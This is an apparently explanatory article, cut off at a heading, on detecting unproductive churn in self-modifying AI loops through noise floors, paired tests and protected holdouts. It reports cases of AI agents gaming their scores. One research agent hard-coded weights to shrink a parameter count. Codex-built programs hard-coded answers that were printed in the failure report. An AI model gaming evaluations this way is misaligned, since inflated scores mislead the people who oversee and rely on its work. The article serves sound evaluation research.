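# Detecting Unproductive Churn in Self-Modifying and Self-Tuning AI Systems

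## Repeated self-modification and what counts as progress

Some AI systems change themselves while they are in use. A coding agent may rewrite its own instructions, an assistant may edit its notes, and a training program may adjust its settings between runs. These systems usually make dozens or hundreds of changes in a row, keeping those that raise a measured score. Unproductive churn occurs when a system keeps accepting changes but gets no better at the work its users want done. It wastes computing time, and it is hard to notice because every accepted change raised the score.

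### The modification loop

A modification loop is a process that repeatedly proposes a change to a system, scores the result, and keeps or discards the change. It runs in five steps:

1. Propose: a program, nowadays often a language model, writes a changed version of the system, the candidate.
2. Run: the candidate works through a fixed set of tasks or a fixed amount of training.
3. Score: an evaluation script reduces the outcome to one number.
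4. Keep or discard: if the candidate's score is better, it replaces the incumbent, which is the version currently kept. Otherwise the incumbent stays.
5. Repeat: the next proposal starts from whichever version survived.

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), which Andrej Karpathy published in March 2026, is a small and well-documented loop of this kind. It is a tool for improving the training of a small language model overnight. An AI coding agent edits a single file, which holds the model, the optimizer and the training procedure. A human writes the agent's instructions, and the agent may not change the data preparation or the evaluation. Each experiment trains for exactly five minutes, so about twelve fit into an hour. The agent keeps an edit if validation bits per byte falls. This score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text outside its training data.

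VentureBeat reported that the agent ran 126 experiments in one night and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. The agent used this score to choose its changes, so the overnight drop alone cannot establish that the model improved. VentureBeat also reported a separate two-day run in which the agent tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 that helped. One user asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set.

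The two-day run has better support. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the record page of Karpathy's open training project, a private version of autoresearch found the 20 changes on a model of depth 12, and Karpathy then applied them to a larger model of depth 24. The training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on 22 evaluations fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy trained the new version five times, and its average score on those evaluations, 0.2690, was higher than the best of seven runs of the previous record holder. The published version of autoresearch uses neither the larger model nor those evaluations to choose changes. This is good evidence that the changes helped as a group, but Karpathy timed them together, so the leaderboard figures don't show whether each one helped.

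Kahn (2026) pointed out in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent in this experiment tunes a different and much smaller model, not itself. But the keep-or-discard step works the same way, and can go wrong in the same ways, when a system edits its own parts.

A loop may change as little as a single number or as much as its own machinery. The simplest targets are hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that a person or program must choose before training begins. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides the changeable parts of an agent into model, context, tools and architecture, and *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) adds finer divisions, including memory, stored skills and the workflow between agents. Much of the work from 2026 keeps the language model's weights fixed and edits the harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around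 the model.

A loop can also edit its optimizer, the procedure that proposes the changes. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a loop that may edit only the task harness searches predictably, while one that may also rewrite its optimizer can arrive at better search tools but uses more computation. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists one such system, an extension of an earlier agent that rewrites its own source code. An editable optimizer makes a run harder to diagnose because round 10 and round 200 no longer draw their candidates from the same source. A change in the success rate may therefore come from the optimizer and not from the system it is working on.

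A modification loop requires lasting changes to the system, not just extra computation. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that leave a lasting change in prompts, adapters or memory from methods that spend more computation on the current question. A model that samples ten answers and takes the majority answer may do better on that question, but it starts the next one in the same state, so no changes accumulate that could drift or cycle.

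### Progress, oscillation, random drift and hidden drift

Judging a run of changes requires tracking three things: state, score, and true quality. The state is the full content of everything the loop is allowed to change. The score is the number the loop uses to choose between versions. True quality is how well the system does what its users want on the cases it will encounter. Nobody can measure true quality directly, but it can be estimated with a held-out set, a collection of cases that play no part in any choice.

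Progress means that the state moves to new versions and both the score and true quality improve. In an oscillation, the state moves back and forth among the same or nearly the same versions, and true quality does not improve. For example, a language model that is repeatedly asked for improvements can propose reversing its own earlier edit. In random drift, the state keeps reaching new versions, but chance determines which changes stay, and true quality fluctuates around its starting point. Hidden drift is a change in behaviour or true quality that the score does not reflect. The score may rise or stay the same while the system gets worse, or merely different, in some respect that the evaluation leaves out.

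The ten-round traces below are invented. Letters stand for versions of the system, and numbers show the percentage of tasks solved. In every round, the loop scores both the current version and the candidate without reusing earlier scores, and the table gives the score of the version it kept.

| Verdict | Version kept, rounds 1–10 | Score, rounds 1–10 | True quality, rounds 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
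| Progress | A B B C D D E F F G | 60 63 62 66 69 70 72 75 74 78 | 60 62 62 65 68 68 71 74 74 77 |
| Oscillation | A B A B A B A B A B | 60 62 61 63 60 62 61 63 62 61 | 60 60 60 60 60 60 60 60 60 60 |
| Random drift | A B C D E F G H I J | 60 62 61 63 60 62 61 63 62 61 | 60 60 61 60 59 60 60 61 60 60 |
| Hidden drift | A B B C D D E F F G | 60 63 62 66 69 70 72 75 74 78 | 60 61 61 59 57 57 54 52 52 49 |

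Oscillation and random drift have identical scores here and differ only in their sequence of versions. Progress and hidden drift have the same versions and scores and differ only in the last column, so no analysis of the loop's own scores could distinguish them.

In the oscillating row, the loop swaps A for B and back again because the two versions are equally good but their scores vary by chance, and the luckier one wins each round. Each swap is a false commit, a change that the loop keeps although it does not raise true quality. *PACE* (2026) attributes much of the trouble with self-modifying agents to this acceptance step. A run applies its acceptance rule hundreds of times to the same noisy estimate, so false commits accumulate, much as false positives do when a researcher tests many hypotheses on one dataset.

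Hidden drift can happen in a single step. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that was scored on one task by the number of parameters in a model, which it had reduced to six. In the next session, the agent "reached one parameter" in two and a half minutes by turning four of the weights into constants in the Python code. This lowered the count without a corresponding improvement in the model.

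A verdict of progress or churn applies to a stretch of rounds rather than to a system, because the same run can make progress for an hour and then churn for the rest of the night.

### Why a best-so-far curve cannot separate them

The usual picture of a modification loop plots the best score reached so far against the number of experiments. If S₁, S₂, … are the scores in order and higher is better, the curve after n experiments is

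Mₙ = max(S₁, …, Sₙ) = max(Mₙ₋₁, Sₙ).

Mₙ is never smaller than Mₙ₋₁, so the curve rises or stays level however good or bad the candidates are. (For a score such as bits per byte, where lower is better, it falls or stays level.) In the table, the best-so-far curve climbs from 60 to 63 for both the oscillating loop and the drifting loop.

Suppose that every candidate has the same true quality q, and that each score is q plus an independent random error from the same distribution. Each of the first n scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that the newest one sets a record is 1/n. The expected number of "improvements" over the starting version is then 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is between four and five for 126 evaluations and about six for 700. Records come quickly at first and then become rarer, so the curve climbs steeply and flattens, just as it would if there were real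 improvement with diminishing returns. Under the same assumptions, a loop that rescores the incumbent each round instead of using a stored best score does worse, because it accepts about half of all candidates.

Autoresearch found roughly 20 improvements in 700 attempts, well above six, so noise of this simple kind explains them poorly. But an excess of records rules out only pure noise, because a loop that fits its edits to the peculiarities of the validation cases also sets many records.

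Choosing the best-scoring of many versions can by itself make a loss look like a gain. In *Build, Don't Play* (2026), language-model agents developed a program for the card game Hearthstone Battlegrounds. The best of many saved versions appeared to have gained 1.2 to 2.1 points on the random seeds used to choose it, but it had lost 0.7 points on seeds not used to choose it.

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa et al., 2026) reports a loop fitting the cases it was scored on in a production task. The program being developed had to identify which verses of the Quran appear in a noisy speech transcript and split the transcript by verse. The score was the sum of three kinds of error, so lower was better, and an empty program scored 2.0. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each had three runs with the same instructions and budget. Their best scores so far stayed fairly close for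 about 13 experiments, when Claude stopped. Codex went on, for up to 30 experiments, and finished with an average score of 0.007, compared with Claude's 0.078.

Codex beat Claude by a factor of ten on the score curves, but the final Codex programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse identifiers, including one entry that matched a single garbled transcript to its answer. Claude's programs contained none. The agents were scoring themselves on the same recordings they were working on, and the failure report printed the expected answers. The late part of the Codex runs was hidden drift by the definitions above, because the program had begun to look answers up instead of working them out, while the score showed only an improvement. The first study had no held-out recordings, so the effect on true quality is unknown.

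For a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues held out 107 of the 258 recordings, removed the expected answers from the failure report, told both agents about the split and isolated the runs from one another. The memorised answers disappeared, but because all four changes were made at once, the study can't show that the held-out set alone was responsible. Two Codex runs still lowered their scores on the remaining recordings to about 0.008, while Claude's best was 0.044. On the held-out recordings, those two runs scored 0.087 and 0.079, and Claude's best run scored 0.080. The other Codex run lost 0.5 points on one held-out recording that it should have rejected as not recitation. The study does show that a large late improvement in a best-so-far curve can bring no gain on new cases. The late improvement did no harm either, since Codex's programs did somewhat better than Claude's on the held-out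 recordings when rejection errors are excluded.

### What the log must hold

Every later test of a run relies on its log, and recovering a missing entry usually means rerunning the experiment. Autoresearch logs the code version's identifier, the score, the memory used, whether the agent kept the change, and a short description. These fields are enough to draw a best-so-far curve and, with the stored code, to see what changed, but diagnosing a run requires more information.

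Each version should have a fingerprint, a short code that a hash function such as SHA-256 computes from the full state. Identical states always give the same fingerprint, so a return to an earlier version appears in the log as a repeated fingerprint. Changing even a single space gives a completely different fingerprint, so the log should also keep the full text, which can be searched for nearly identical versions. The evaluation should have its own fingerprints too. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) warns that loops with a single score can improve it by changing random seeds or narrowing the validation data. Askarbekuly and colleagues recorded a hash of the dataset and evaluator before any run began. If the loop can rewrite its own proposer, the log should also record the proposer's version.

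The record of a change should include the reason for it. *Self-Harness* (2026) calls for each edit to be recorded with the behaviour it targets, the part of the harness it alters, the evidence that prompted it, and the evaluation result that justifies keeping it. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* goes further by putting the prediction next to the outcome on an experiment card that nobody can alter afterwards. Writing the prediction down beforehand matters because a language model can supply a plausible explanation for any result.

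Results for each case matter because an average can hide gains on some cases and losses on others. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a loop that accepts any version that runs, without comparing scores. In one run, the model GPT-5.6 Sol added a step that shortened the conversation history to help with long tasks. On a banking benchmark, the same step deleted the customer's requests, and the first score on that benchmark fell below the unmodified system's. With a result for every case under every version, an investigator can find the round in which a case began to fail and compare any two versions case by case.

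Knowing the random seed lets researchers repeat an evaluation, or change the seed to check whether a gain persists. Evaluations should also report cost alongside the score. *Infinity Machine* tested a version of its agent with extra written lessons. The score on the development tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944, and the held-out score stayed at 1.000, but the agent spent twice as much because the lessons made it run more experiments.

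Rejected candidates are the easiest entries to lose. Without them, the calculation above has no n, and 20 accepted changes out of 25 look the same as 20 out of 700. Failed attempts also help the loop choose what to try next. *Rehearse* (2026) stores all executed attempts and retrieves the outcomes of similar ones before each choice. *Infinity Machine* kept records that made it possible to compare 104 proposer runs with the version each started from, and 39 had beaten that version's public score. But its first 16 problem runs never reached the system's memory, because two of the programs that collect results looked only at runs stored at the top level. Loops that discard a change by resetting the code repository can also lose candidates, because the reset takes the rejected version off the current branch and git eventually deletes versions that no branch or tag refers to. Each candidate therefore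 needs a tag or a separate copy before the reset.

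## Measuring the noise in the score

A difference between two scores means little until an investigator knows how much the score varies when the system stays the same. The first test of a modification loop is therefore to evaluate one unchanged version several times and look at the spread of its scores, which is called the noise floor.

### Evaluating an unchanged system

The procedure has four steps:

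1. Freeze the version from which the loop starts.
2. Evaluate it several times, exactly as the loop evaluates a candidate, with the same cases, number of attempts, time limits and hardware.
3. Compute the standard deviation s of the scores.
4. Multiply s by 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8.

The √2 accounts for the noise in both scores being compared, and the 1.96 is there because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. *DecoyCount* (2026), a benchmark of visual counting, applies this rule. Its developers ran every model and condition three times before comparing any of them. The pooled standard deviation was 0.70 percentage points, so they call any difference below 1.93 points flat. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) builds a similar step into a research agent, which runs a fixed baseline with several random seeds before it counts any change as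 an improvement.

Suppose a system solves 20, 22, 19, 21 and 18 of the same 40 cases in five evaluations. Its scores are 50, 55, 47.5, 52.5 and 45%, so s is 4.0 points and the noise floor is 11 points. If a candidate scores 10 points higher than the incumbent in a single evaluation, the difference could still be due to luck.

With only a few repeats, s is a rough estimate of the true standard deviation. For normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for the true value runs from 0.5 to 6.3 times s after three evaluations, from 0.6 to 2.9 times after five, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times after ten. In *How I Built Eval Tools for Karpathy's Autoresearch*, Sharon describes how he first tried to set the floor from a single baseline run, found it too noisy, and used the last five experiments instead. But those experiments ran different versions of the code, so their spread mixes noise with real differences.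 *AutoScientists* (2026), a system of cooperating research agents, avoids this by using pairs of runs of identical code. Sharon had reason to worry about noise, because 700 experiments had produced six "improvements", about as many as 700 equally good candidates would produce by chance.

Recording results for each case allows a much better estimate of the noise from the same runs. The variance of each case's repeated results is averaged over the N cases and divided by N, and the square root gives the standard deviation of the overall score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated 100 questions with five runs each. The variance estimate based on the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the case-by-case estimate. The case-by-case method works only if chance affects each case independently. It fails when one source of chance affects many cases at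 once, as a training seed or an early entry in an agent's memory can.

### One source of randomness at a time

Repeated evaluations reveal only the randomness that differs between them. To find out where the noise comes from, hold everything fixed except one source.

| Source | Hold fixed | Repeat or change |
|---|---|---|
| Answer sampling | Version, cases, hardware | The system's attempts at each case |
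| Grading by a model | The stored answers | The grading |
| Training seed | Code, data, test cases | The training run |
| Choice of cases | Version | The evaluation, on other cases of the same kind |
| Task order | Tasks, starting memory | The whole run, with the tasks shuffled |
| Hardware | Version, cases | The evaluation, with more or less time, memory and processing power |

Answer sampling alone can produce differences as large as many published improvements. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of twelve coding agent configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

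Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model choose its most likely next token each time, but this did not remove the spread, because computational details such as rounding and batching still vary. Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens and then worded the next sentence differently. One then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

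Lowering the temperature also changes the system under test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a set of true/false questions where the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, which triples the variance due to the choice of questions.

A language model that grades answers adds its own noise to the score. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, graded the same stored runs three times and found standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.0 points. Fully rerunning the agents gave standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points.

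For a loop that trains models, the seed is often the main concern. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that retraining a model with only the seed changed produced a spread roughly twice the usual error bar. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites a study of 693 runs of unchanged training code, which estimates that a check with one seed would count about one in seven useless changes as improvements. The paper's own 26 runs on a version of autoresearch varied the initial weights but not the data order, so they may understate the noise.

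Hardware can matter even more. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point gap in scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, between the setups with the most and the fewest machine resources. The developers of Terminal-Bench 4.0 have since recalibrated the time, processing power and memory for its tasks. If a loop evaluates its incumbent on a lightly loaded machine and its candidates on a busy one, the resulting difference in scores can look like an effect of its edits.

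### The best of many equal candidates

Rerunning the same cases can't show how the score would change with other cases, but a formula can estimate it. If a system solves a share p of cases and the score comes from n independent cases with one attempt each, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 50% accuracy on 40 cases, the standard error is √(0.25/40), or 7.9 percentage points. This includes variation from both the choice of cases and the randomness in each attempt.

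Real results agree fairly well with this figure. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) took published results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified and repeatedly drew 40 of the 500 tasks at random. The scores had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. A slightly lower figure is expected because many of the systems did not score near 50% and the draws came from only 500 tasks.

Related cases carry less information than independent ones. When Qiu drew 20 tasks from each of two software projects, the standard deviation rose to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks provided about as much information as 26 randomly drawn ones. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such data, and on one reading-comprehension test they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors.

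The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, also tends to be too narrow for small sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred cases and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. If a system solves 40 of 40 cases, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 91% to 100%.

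A loop makes the problem worse by picking the highest score. Suppose it tries 100 candidates that are all truly at 50%, each scored independently on 40 cases. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would score about 70% and look 20 points better than it is. The expected excess is 12 points with ten candidates and 26 with 1,000.

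In practice, a loop usually scores all its candidates on the same cases, so their errors are not independent. An easy set of 40 raises every score together and does not help any candidate to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for the expected excess:

excess = √(V(1 − λ)) × m_N

V is the variance of a score's total error, λ is the share of that variance common to all candidates, and m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws (2.51 for N = 100). If λ is 0.9, the winner's expected excess falls from 20 points to about 6.

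The shared part of the error remains, so all 100 scores may still be too high or too low as estimates of true quality. A candidate may also happen to be strong on these 40 cases, and it will keep that advantage however often the loop reruns them, so detecting it requires new cases.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Shared cases are useful when the question is which of two versions is better. A paired comparison subtracts the incumbent's result from the candidate's on each case and then averages the differences. For scores A and B,

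Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is positive when both versions tend to fail the same cases, as successive versions in a loop usually do. Suppose the incumbent solves 20 of 40 cases. The candidate solves six that the incumbent failed and fails two that it solved, for a total of 24 and a gain of 10 percentage points. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 11.1 points, while pairing them gives 6.9, because the 32 cases with equal results add little noise. Even with pairing, the gain is less than one and a half standard errors.

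Pairing works best when combined with repeated attempts. Wang calculates how large a difference in accuracy is needed to distinguish two models that score near 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 percentage points, and pairing lowers this to 8. Also averaging over many attempts at each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) seems to conflict with this. It tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs for each of two prompts, and found that even unlimited repetition would narrow a model's confidence interval by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. But those figures are for the uncertainty in a single model's score, most of which came from the choice of problems. Pairing removes much of that uncertainty, and what remains is mostly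 random variation between attempts, which repetition does reduce. The study also used a low temperature, 0.3, at which answers vary less. An investigator can find out which source of uncertainty is larger with a pilot of two or three runs, which the study found was enough to estimate both.

### Loops that learn from their own results

Repeatedly evaluating a finished version is not enough when early results shape what the system does later. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that let an agent write notes after each task and consult them later. Agent Workflow Memory turns successful attempts into short step-by-step workflows and shows all of them to the agent. ReasoningBank draws more general lessons from successes and failures, and retrieves the most relevant ones.

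The agents, running on GPT-5-mini, worked through three benchmarks of web tasks: WebArena (812 tasks), VisualWebArena (910 tasks) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). Ye and colleagues ran each method through the whole sequence three times, and ran the agent without memory three times. On the first two benchmarks, they repeated the memory runs with the tasks in two shuffled orders. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved.

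| Benchmark and order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, default | 54.8 | 54.1 | 56.3 |
| WebArena, shuffled (two orders) | – | 49.1, 49.8 | 49.8, 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, default | 54.9 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| VisualWebArena, shuffled (two orders) | – | 52.4, 52.9 | 56.0, 56.4 |
| SCUBA, default | 29.7 | 28.0 | 31.1 |

ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points on WebArena had a p-value of 0.23, so differences between runs could easily explain it. After three more runs of each kind, the gain was 1.4 points and the p-value was 0.07. When the tasks were shuffled, the gain became an average loss of 4.5 points. The default order runs roughly from easy to hard, which gives the agent early successes to learn from, and real users can't be expected to send their requests in that order. On VisualWebArena, however, ReasoningBank did slightly better than the agent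 without memory in every order.

Memory also tended to make scores vary more between runs. Across the three benchmarks' 12 subject areas and two memory methods, the standard deviation between runs rose in 17 of 24 comparisons, fell in five and stayed the same in two. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory, 7.8 with ReasoningBank and 2.8 with Agent Workflow Memory.

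The count of 17 is weaker evidence than it looks, because each standard deviation comes from three runs and each baseline appears in two comparisons. With six runs of ReasoningBank on WebArena, the spread was still larger in five of six areas. The pattern was weaker with other models, where the spread rose in 7 of 12 comparisons for GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Memory can clearly increase the variation between runs, but not with every model. Even so, runs of the same method differed by up to 9.4 points in one area with Gemini and 13.2 with GPT-OSS, so a single run was unreliable with all three models.

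The map website in WebArena shows how the amplification works. The site sometimes failed to load a route, and the agent then estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the straight-line distance between two points on a globe. The grader sometimes accepted the estimate, so the agent saved the method as a lesson and used it on later tasks. The earlier the lesson entered the memory, the more often the agent retrieved it. Whether a page loaded early in a run could therefore change which methods the agent used later, even if nothing else differed between runs.

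Good and bad luck on separate tasks mostly cancel out in the average, unless the system carries memory from one task to the next. One accident then pushes many later results in the same direction. If the chance errors within a run have an average correlation r, the variance of the average over n tasks is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be for independent tasks. For 180 tasks, a correlation of just 0.02 more than doubles the standard deviation of the average.

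Showing that a loop improves systems therefore requires repeating the whole loop. Suppose the true quality of the final version varies between runs of the loop with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each evaluation adds noise of 1.5 points. Averaging ten evaluations of one final version estimates the loop's typical result with a standard error of 3.0 points. Running the loop five times and evaluating each final version once reduces the standard error to 1.5 points. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained in grid worlds, uses a fuller version of this calculation with separate terms for training seeds, test maps and evaluation noise. Repeated evaluations of one final version show only whether that version is better than the one it replaced. Loops without a memory can also need whole-run repeats. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) reports that results from an unchanged prompt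 search varied by several points between seeds.

### How many cases and runs are enough

A simple version of Miller's sample-size formula gives the number of independent cases for a paired comparison:

n ≈ 8v/δ²

Here δ is the smallest gain worth finding, and v is the variance of the difference between the two versions' results on a case. The 8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gain. With one pass-or-fail attempt per case, v is roughly the share of cases on which the versions disagree.

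If two versions disagree on 20% of cases, detecting a gain of 5 points (δ = 0.05) takes about 8 × 0.2/0.0025 = 640 cases. Detecting half that gain takes four times as many. With 40 cases, the loop can reliably detect only a gain of nearly 20 points, which would require the candidate to do better on almost every case where the two versions disagree.

In his example, Miller uses v = 1/9 and calculates that detecting a gain of 3 points takes 969 questions. But his stated assumptions, evenly spread scores with a correlation of 0.5, give v = 1/12 and about 727 questions.

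If the set of cases is fixed and only the number of repeat runs can change, each version needs about 16s²/δ² runs to detect a gain of δ, where s is the standard deviation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks. For that value, their table lists 2 runs of each agent to detect a gain of 5 points, 9 for 2 points and 36 for 1 point. These runs can show which agent is better only on those 500 tasks.

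The same rule applies to repeats of a whole loop. If runs of the loop and the baseline both vary by 3 points, detecting a 3-point advantage takes 16 runs of each. Ye and colleagues put the cost of one pass through WebArena without memory at about $25, so the 32 runs would cost around $800, and far more with an expensive model.

When that isn't feasible, the first remedy is to stop looking for small gains. Several changes that are each expected to add one point can be tested together, as Karpathy's 20 changes were, though the test won't show which of them helped. A finer score also helps. When an answer is a single token, Miller recommends scoring the probability that the model gives to the correct token, which removes the randomness of sampling. New cases should come from many different sources. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, for their benchmark, repeating old cases becomes worthwhile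 once a new case costs more than about 3.5 attempts.

Repeating only the runs whose results are in doubt also saves money. AutoScientists reruns a candidate with a second seed only when its gain is too small to distinguish from noise. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports running every unchanged agent three times and most modified ones once, using the unchanged agent's noise floor for both. It also reports rerunning some modified agents to check the assumption that the modification doesn't change the noise. That assumption is risky for an edit that adds memory, given what Ye and colleagues found. If the budget runs out while a gain is still below the noise floor, the log should list the gain as unresolved so that later rounds don't treat it as an established improvement.

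## Testing a single change before keeping it

The noise floor shows how far a score can move by chance, but a loop also needs a rule for which gains to keep. Most loops use the greedy rule, which keeps any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent.

### The greedy rule as a series of tests

Each use of the greedy rule is a hypothesis test with a very lax threshold. Suppose a candidate is no better than the incumbent, the two disagree on eight of 40 search cases, and each of those eight is equally likely to go either way. The versions tie with probability 70/256, so the candidate scores higher 36% of the time. A conventional test would accept such a candidate at most 5% of the time. After 200 such candidates, the loop would have kept about 73 useless changes.

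Trying several candidates per round makes this worse, partly because the luckiest one wins. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) also models greedy selection with an error that all candidates in a round share, because they are compared with the same incumbent on the same cases. If the incumbent happens to do badly in that round, every candidate looks better than it is.

The loop also reuses its data. Each result influences the next proposal, so later candidates are no longer independent of the cases used to test them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the problem using data with no signal. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. A simulated analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same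 direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst had used the holdout set only to check attributes, but this still made it unreliable for evaluating the classifier.

### Testing once on a fixed set of cases

The simplest improvement on the greedy rule is a paired test with a fixed number of cases. The loop counts wins, which are cases that only the candidate solves, and losses, which only the incumbent solves. Cases with equal results drop out. If the candidate is no better, each of the m remaining decisive cases is a win with probability at most 1/2, so the p-value for w wins is

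p = P(Binomial(m, 1/2) ≥ w).

This is the one-sided exact McNemar test. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia et al., 2026) uses it as the acceptance rule for agents that edit a skills document. Eight wins and no losses give p = 0.004, while five wins and three losses give p = 0.36. The earlier candidate, with six wins and two losses on 40 cases, gives p = 0.14, so the test would reject it despite its 10-point gain.

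Wang and colleagues also let the user weight losses more heavily than wins, to protect cases the system already solved. If a loss counts double, there must be evidence that the candidate wins more than two thirds of the decisive cases. With DeepSeek-V4 under the greedy rule, accepted edits broke between 2.5% and 42.8% of previously solved cases, depending on the benchmark.

A fixed-size test is valid only if the loop chooses the number of cases beforehand and checks the result once. Sengupta (2026) objects in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* that self-modifying agents violate this condition by inspecting their statistics every round. If a loop checks the p-value after every decisive case and keeps the candidate as soon as the p-value falls to 0.05, a useless candidate has about a 10% chance of passing within 20 decisive cases. That chance rises as more cases arrive.

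The Bonferroni correction, the usual one for multiple tests, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 200 candidates and a total error of 5%, each test must reach p = 0.00025, which requires 12 wins without a loss. An open-ended loop has no fixed number of tests, but it can allot a smaller share of the error to each successive test. These corrections all assume that each test is valid on its own, so they don't fix the problem of reused data.

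### Fresh cases and protected test sets

Fresh cases solve the problem of reuse if the loop draws them after the candidate is final, but this requires many cases. At the 640 cases per comparison calculated earlier, testing 200 candidates would use 128,000.

A less resource-intensive option is to hide one test set from the proposer and release only the decision to keep or discard each candidate. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) proves that a loop can reuse such a set for a limited number of acceptances. The proof counts the sequences of decisions the proposer could have seen. If the loop accepts at most k of T candidates, there are at most about (T + 1)^k such sequences, and the test set must be large enough to keep scores accurate for all of them. For 200 candidates and five acceptances, this takes about 1,300 additional cases if scores must be accurate to within 10 points. The guarantee fails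 if the proposer sees the scores, the cases or the system's answers to them.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use a similar argument for machine-learning competitions, where participants submit repeatedly and adjust their models to the leaderboard. The Ladder works as follows:

1. Score the new submission on the hidden labels.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than a margin η, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of η.
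3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

A participant whose submission fails to clear the margin η learns nothing about how close it came. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the published best score can improve only about 1/η times, which limits how much information leaks. Blum and Hardt prove that for a suitable margin, the error of the published best score grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), for k submissions and n cases. This holds however the participant chooses the submissions.

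The competition site Kaggle published every score to five decimal places, which left it open to a simple attack. The attacker submits random labels, keeps the submissions that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them on each label. After k submissions, the vote's leaderboard score exceeds its true quality by an amount proportional to √(k/n), where n is the number of leaderboard labels. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 leaderboard labels. Kaggle's scores became strongly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce among k random submissions. When they applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality competition, the ranking hardly changed, so the margin did little harm to honest participants.

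The Ladder's proof offers little protection at the scale of most modification loops. With 4,000 cases, a margin of 0.1 and 200 rounds, it guarantees only that the best score is within about 22 percentage points of the truth. A fixed margin that works for a whole competition is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the margin at one standard error of the paired difference. They call its significance test "primarily heuristic", and it corresponds to a significance level of roughly 0.15. The candidate with six wins and two losses would pass it, since its gain of 10 points exceeds the standard error of 7. Parallel searches weaken the Ladder further. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. Much the same applies to a loop with several branches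 that pool their results.

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout algorithm, Thresholdout, checks whether a result on the visible data also holds on a hidden holdout set. If the two scores differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the visible score, and the analyst learns only that this score was about right. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops returning scores when the budget runs out. The number of checks it can perform grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting.

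In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result, but Dwork and colleagues set the threshold and the noise well below the values their proof requires. Under the proof, answering 200 questions to within 10 points with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million holdout cases for each unit of the budget. Both methods are therefore more useful to a small loop for their design principles of hiding the test cases and revealing as little as possible about the scores.

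### A test that can stop at any time

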